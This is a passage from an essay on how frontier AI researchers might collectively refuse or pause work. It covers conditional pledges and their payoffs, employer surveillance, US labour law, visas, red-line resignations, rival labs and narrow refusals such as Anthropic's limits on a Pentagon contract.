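Coxon also needed support from people who stayed. A reader could have dismissed him as one disillusioned employee until Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger's statement was persuasive because he still worked for Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing it. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had resigned in August, nobody on the current staff could have confirmed them.

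The case for staying looks strongest for people whose job is to find and report dangers, as long as they can still speak about them, and weakest for people in Coxon's old job, who make the models more capable and might someday influence a decision. People in that job would do well to write down in advance what would make them leave, because their judgment may change after they have worked there for a while.

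### How a conditional pledge would work

A researcher may believe that refusing alone would be useless but that refusing with a thousand others would do a lot of good. A conditional pledge lets her promise to join a mass refusal without the risk of having to refuse alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online for comment in 2026, sets out such a pledge for the staff of AI companies. It was partly inspired by a moratorium among synthetic biologists, who agreed to stop working towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

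The organisers would first survey staff on whether any version of the pledge would attract them. If one did, the organisers would build a secure website where each signer would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open. It provisionally counts seven companies as frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek.

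People would sign with their real names, and the website would verify where they worked. It would publish the names only if enough people signed. Until then, it would show only the number of signers at each company, without naming the company. A visitor might see 27 signers at one organisation and 98 at another. Signers could watch the totals approach the number needed for publication and make plans.

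A signer could walk away without resigning, by taking holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave. She could also walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

Suppose there are 100 researchers and the pledge takes effect when 60 have signed. Each person who then stops work loses 1. If the threshold is met, all 100 gain 3, whether they signed or not.

| Others who sign | Result for her if she signs | Result if she does not | Difference |
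|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 60 or more | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 | −1 |

If she refused without a conditional pledge and 58 or fewer others did the same, she would lose 1 without causing a stoppage. The pledge reduces that loss to zero. It doesn't change the bottom row, where the stoppage goes ahead without her and she does better by letting the others refuse.

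Whether she should sign therefore depends on how likely her signature is to be the deciding one. Signing is the better choice for her, on average, if the chance that exactly 59 others sign is more than half the chance that 60 or more others do. If all 100 decide separately, without seeing a tally, and each is equally likely to sign, they settle at the probability of signing that makes signing and not signing equally attractive. With these numbers, that probability is about 52 percent, and the pledge reaches 60 signatures only about 6 percent of the time, although everybody would be better off if it did.

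A public tally helps, because once it reaches 59, any of the other 41 people can gain 2 by signing. But each of the 41 would still prefer one of the others to do it. The organisers could remove this temptation by requiring all 100 signatures. Signing could then never leave anyone worse off, since nobody could benefit without contributing. However, a single person could then block the pledge by refusing to sign.

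A researcher who thinks it wrong to build these systems is also less tempted to leave stopping to her colleagues, because she doesn't see it as purely a sacrifice.

In the actual proposal, the pledge takes effect only if every company reaches *N* signers. If 500 people signed at each of six companies and the seventh was one short of *N*, all of them would go to work as usual. The number of signers needed is also large. Wang's guess implies that the frontier companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Sixty percent of them would be between 8,000 and 10,000, at least six times as many as had signed a petition that required no sacrifice. Far fewer might be enough if they were the people most needed to train a new model.

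According to the proposal, the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high tally would show that many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and a low one would show that they were reluctant to act and that governments therefore could not leave the industry to regulate itself. This argument is a little too convenient, since both results support regulation. The proposal also raises the concern that the public thinks the danger can't be severe if researchers go on working, and a tally of 27 might well confirm that impression.

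### Secrecy, money and the law

In the example, signing a pledge that fails does her no harm, but only if her employer never finds out. If there were a one in ten chance that the company would discover her name, and discovery hurt her as much as refusing, her average loss from signing a failed pledge would be 0.1. That could be enough to deter her if the pledge seemed unlikely to succeed.

The proposal has no solution to this problem. It says there seems to be no risk-free way to check a work email address, and that the check itself might alert the employer. Companies can also investigate. Hindustan Times reports that before OpenAI fired the three researchers, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set Signal messages to disappear. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, because a person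 agonising over a leak tends to reread it.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns, but employees have to base their decisions on what they believe. Wang told those who remained that "you could be next, without being told why" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Many were already cautious. When akrolsmir copied the petition's list of signers on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though their own executives were signing.

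The cost of refusing also varies far more than in the example. A researcher who would lose millions of dollars in unvested shares might face a cost of 5 or 10 against a benefit of 3, and she would not sign at any threshold. One reader of *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post about joint resignations, concluded from the unvested shares alone that organising the staff was probably not worth much effort. Shares that employees already own can also be a problem if employees must promise not to criticise the company in order to keep them, as OpenAI required until 2024.

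Visas are another obstacle. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad, according to figures the pledge proposal cites. Those who hold an H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The post on joint resignations suggests that non-profits could hire them, since non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on these visas. But the work would have to be genuine, and a small charity might suddenly have to employ dozens of expensive people.

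American labour law offers some protection to employees who act together. Two bloggers have reached different conclusions about it, and neither account is legal advice. According to Astral Codex Ten, the more hopeful of the two, the law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, even without an officially recognised union. A company may not fire them for joining a group, talking to its members, planning demands or striking over workplace conditions. Some safety demands concern those conditions, including demands for whistleblower protection and for staffing of safety teams. Demands about AI that improves itself also do, because such AI would take the researchers' own jobs.

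The danger to everybody else probably does not count as a workplace issue in law. A general disaster counts only if it would damage working conditions more than everything else, and human extinction would not. A stoppage openly meant to slow AI down would therefore probably have little legal protection.

*What if AI safety employees unionised* lists further limits. Employers have to negotiate about pay, hours and other terms of employment, but not about business strategy. The law does not protect supervisors, who might include people who lead research teams. A reader replied that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor, and that the test includes the power to hire, fire or discipline. Since the Supreme Court's Mackay Radio decision of 1938, companies have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands. The strikers then go on a list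 for rehiring and may wait a long time. According to a later addition to the post, the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig largely disagreed with this pessimism and made a union seem more possible.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the law matters less than how scarce the strikers' skills are. A company could legally dismiss a dozen leading researchers for an unprotected strike, but it would struggle to replace them and the dismissals would be widely reported. That may protect the dozen, but it does little for a junior engineer on a visa, who would take the same risk with much less bargaining power. Union contracts can address some of this with clauses on immigration or on shares that keep vesting during a strike, but the employer has to agree to them. Sympathisers could set up a strike fund without the company's agreement.

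### Rivals, triggers and going back to work

People often describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing agreement that no laboratory can slow down alone. A pledge that covers every company is an attempt to solve this problem, but it can't leave any company out. Chinese researchers who signed might face government scrutiny and worse than losing their jobs, so the organisers may have to choose between a pledge that never takes effect and one that excludes Alibaba and DeepSeek.

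Leaving companies out of a stoppage limits how long it can last. One reader of the proposal compared model scores and estimated that the companies he did not trust, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders. If staff at those companies kept working, a three-month stoppage elsewhere could erase most or all of that lead, and a year-long one would put them ahead.

A head count is at least a clear trigger. The post on joint resignations instead proposes that employees agree to resign together if their company crosses certain red lines. Management can then avoid the resignations by staying within those lines, but the lines are hard to draw. If they cover minor offenses, nobody will believe that people would give up a fortune over them. If they cover only offenses serious enough to make the threat believable, the company may not cross them until it is too late for resignations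 to help.

An employer who knew about the red lines would also look for ways around them. If staff promised to resign when the company trained a model "without adequate safeguards", the company would call its safeguards adequate. The post suggests that an outside body could judge whether the company had crossed a line, but says this may only pass the problem on to that body. The conditional pledge has a milder version of this problem, since signers who promise to stop "AI model advancement" have to decide what counts. For example, research into how a model works internally can make it safer but also help the company improve it.

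Nobody could force the signers to keep their word. The proposal relies on publishing their names once the trigger is met, to embarrass anyone who stayed at work. It also lets people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, as they would have to if they moved to another company. The tally might therefore fall as it neared the threshold and signers realised they were about to lose their pay. The organisers could close the list to withdrawals shortly before the trigger, but fewer people might then sign.

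The proposal is least specific about how the stoppage would end. After *K* months the signers could go back, if the company still wanted them, and they might find that AI agents had kept much of the work going. The stoppage would have helped if governments had passed a law or safety researchers had solved a problem in the meantime. If not, the signers would return to the same race and would probably be harder to persuade to walk out again. They could instead promise to stay away until a stated condition was met, such as an agreement on outside inspection. That would give them something to bargain for, but the lack of an end date would deter people from signing.

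*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post about pauses that companies themselves impose, warns that bored or angry researchers may join a competitor and speed up its work. It recommends offering staff early warning, other projects or even years of paid leave. A company that wanted to pause could offer all of these, but a company whose staff had walked out against its wishes is unlikely to do so.

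### Refusing everything or refusing one task

Nearly all of these problems get smaller if people refuse less. Anthropic showed this as a company in February 2026. It was willing to continue a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without a human operator. Futurism's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration* reports that the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". Groups representing 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their own employers to refuse the same two uses, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI had similar limits.

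So many people could support this refusal because it was narrow. Someone could back it and still think that frontier AI was good or that military work was acceptable. Because it was narrow, it also did nothing to slow the development of more capable models. The Pentagon could also switch to other models, and the workers warned that it would quickly look for ones without such limits. Google announced its own classified contract two months later.

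An employee can do much the same by turning down one project and carrying on with the rest of her job, as nine Google engineers did in 2018. She keeps her salary, access and colleagues, and leaves the company to decide whether to fire her. Firing a respected researcher for refusing work she thought wrong could upset many others, so managers have a reason to negotiate. But it is easier for them to give the task to someone else and move her to a job where she matters less. Such a refusal is also hard for outsiders to check, unlike a resignation, and she can easily persuade herself that her other work is harmless.

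Researchers who refuse all frontier work don't have to sort harmless tasks from harmful ones. *A frontier AI company should shut down* applies the idea to a whole company. One objection is that the most careful company would then stop doing safety research. The paper suggests that the company spend everything it has on that research, and on getting countries to cooperate, until the money runs out. The research would then continue for a few years, but the researchers would gradually lose access to the newest models, which Anthropic's founders thought safety research needed.

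A conditional pledge also works much better for a narrow refusal than for a broad one. Perhaps 100 people in the industry know how to train a particular design that would make models harder to monitor. They could sign a pledge not to build it that takes effect once 60 have signed, which is far more practical than finding thousands of signers at seven companies. Each signer would give up little because they could keep working on other designs, and it would be fairly clear when the pledge took effect and what it ruled out. The other 40 could still build the design, so the 60 would have to include enough of the people who are essential to the work.
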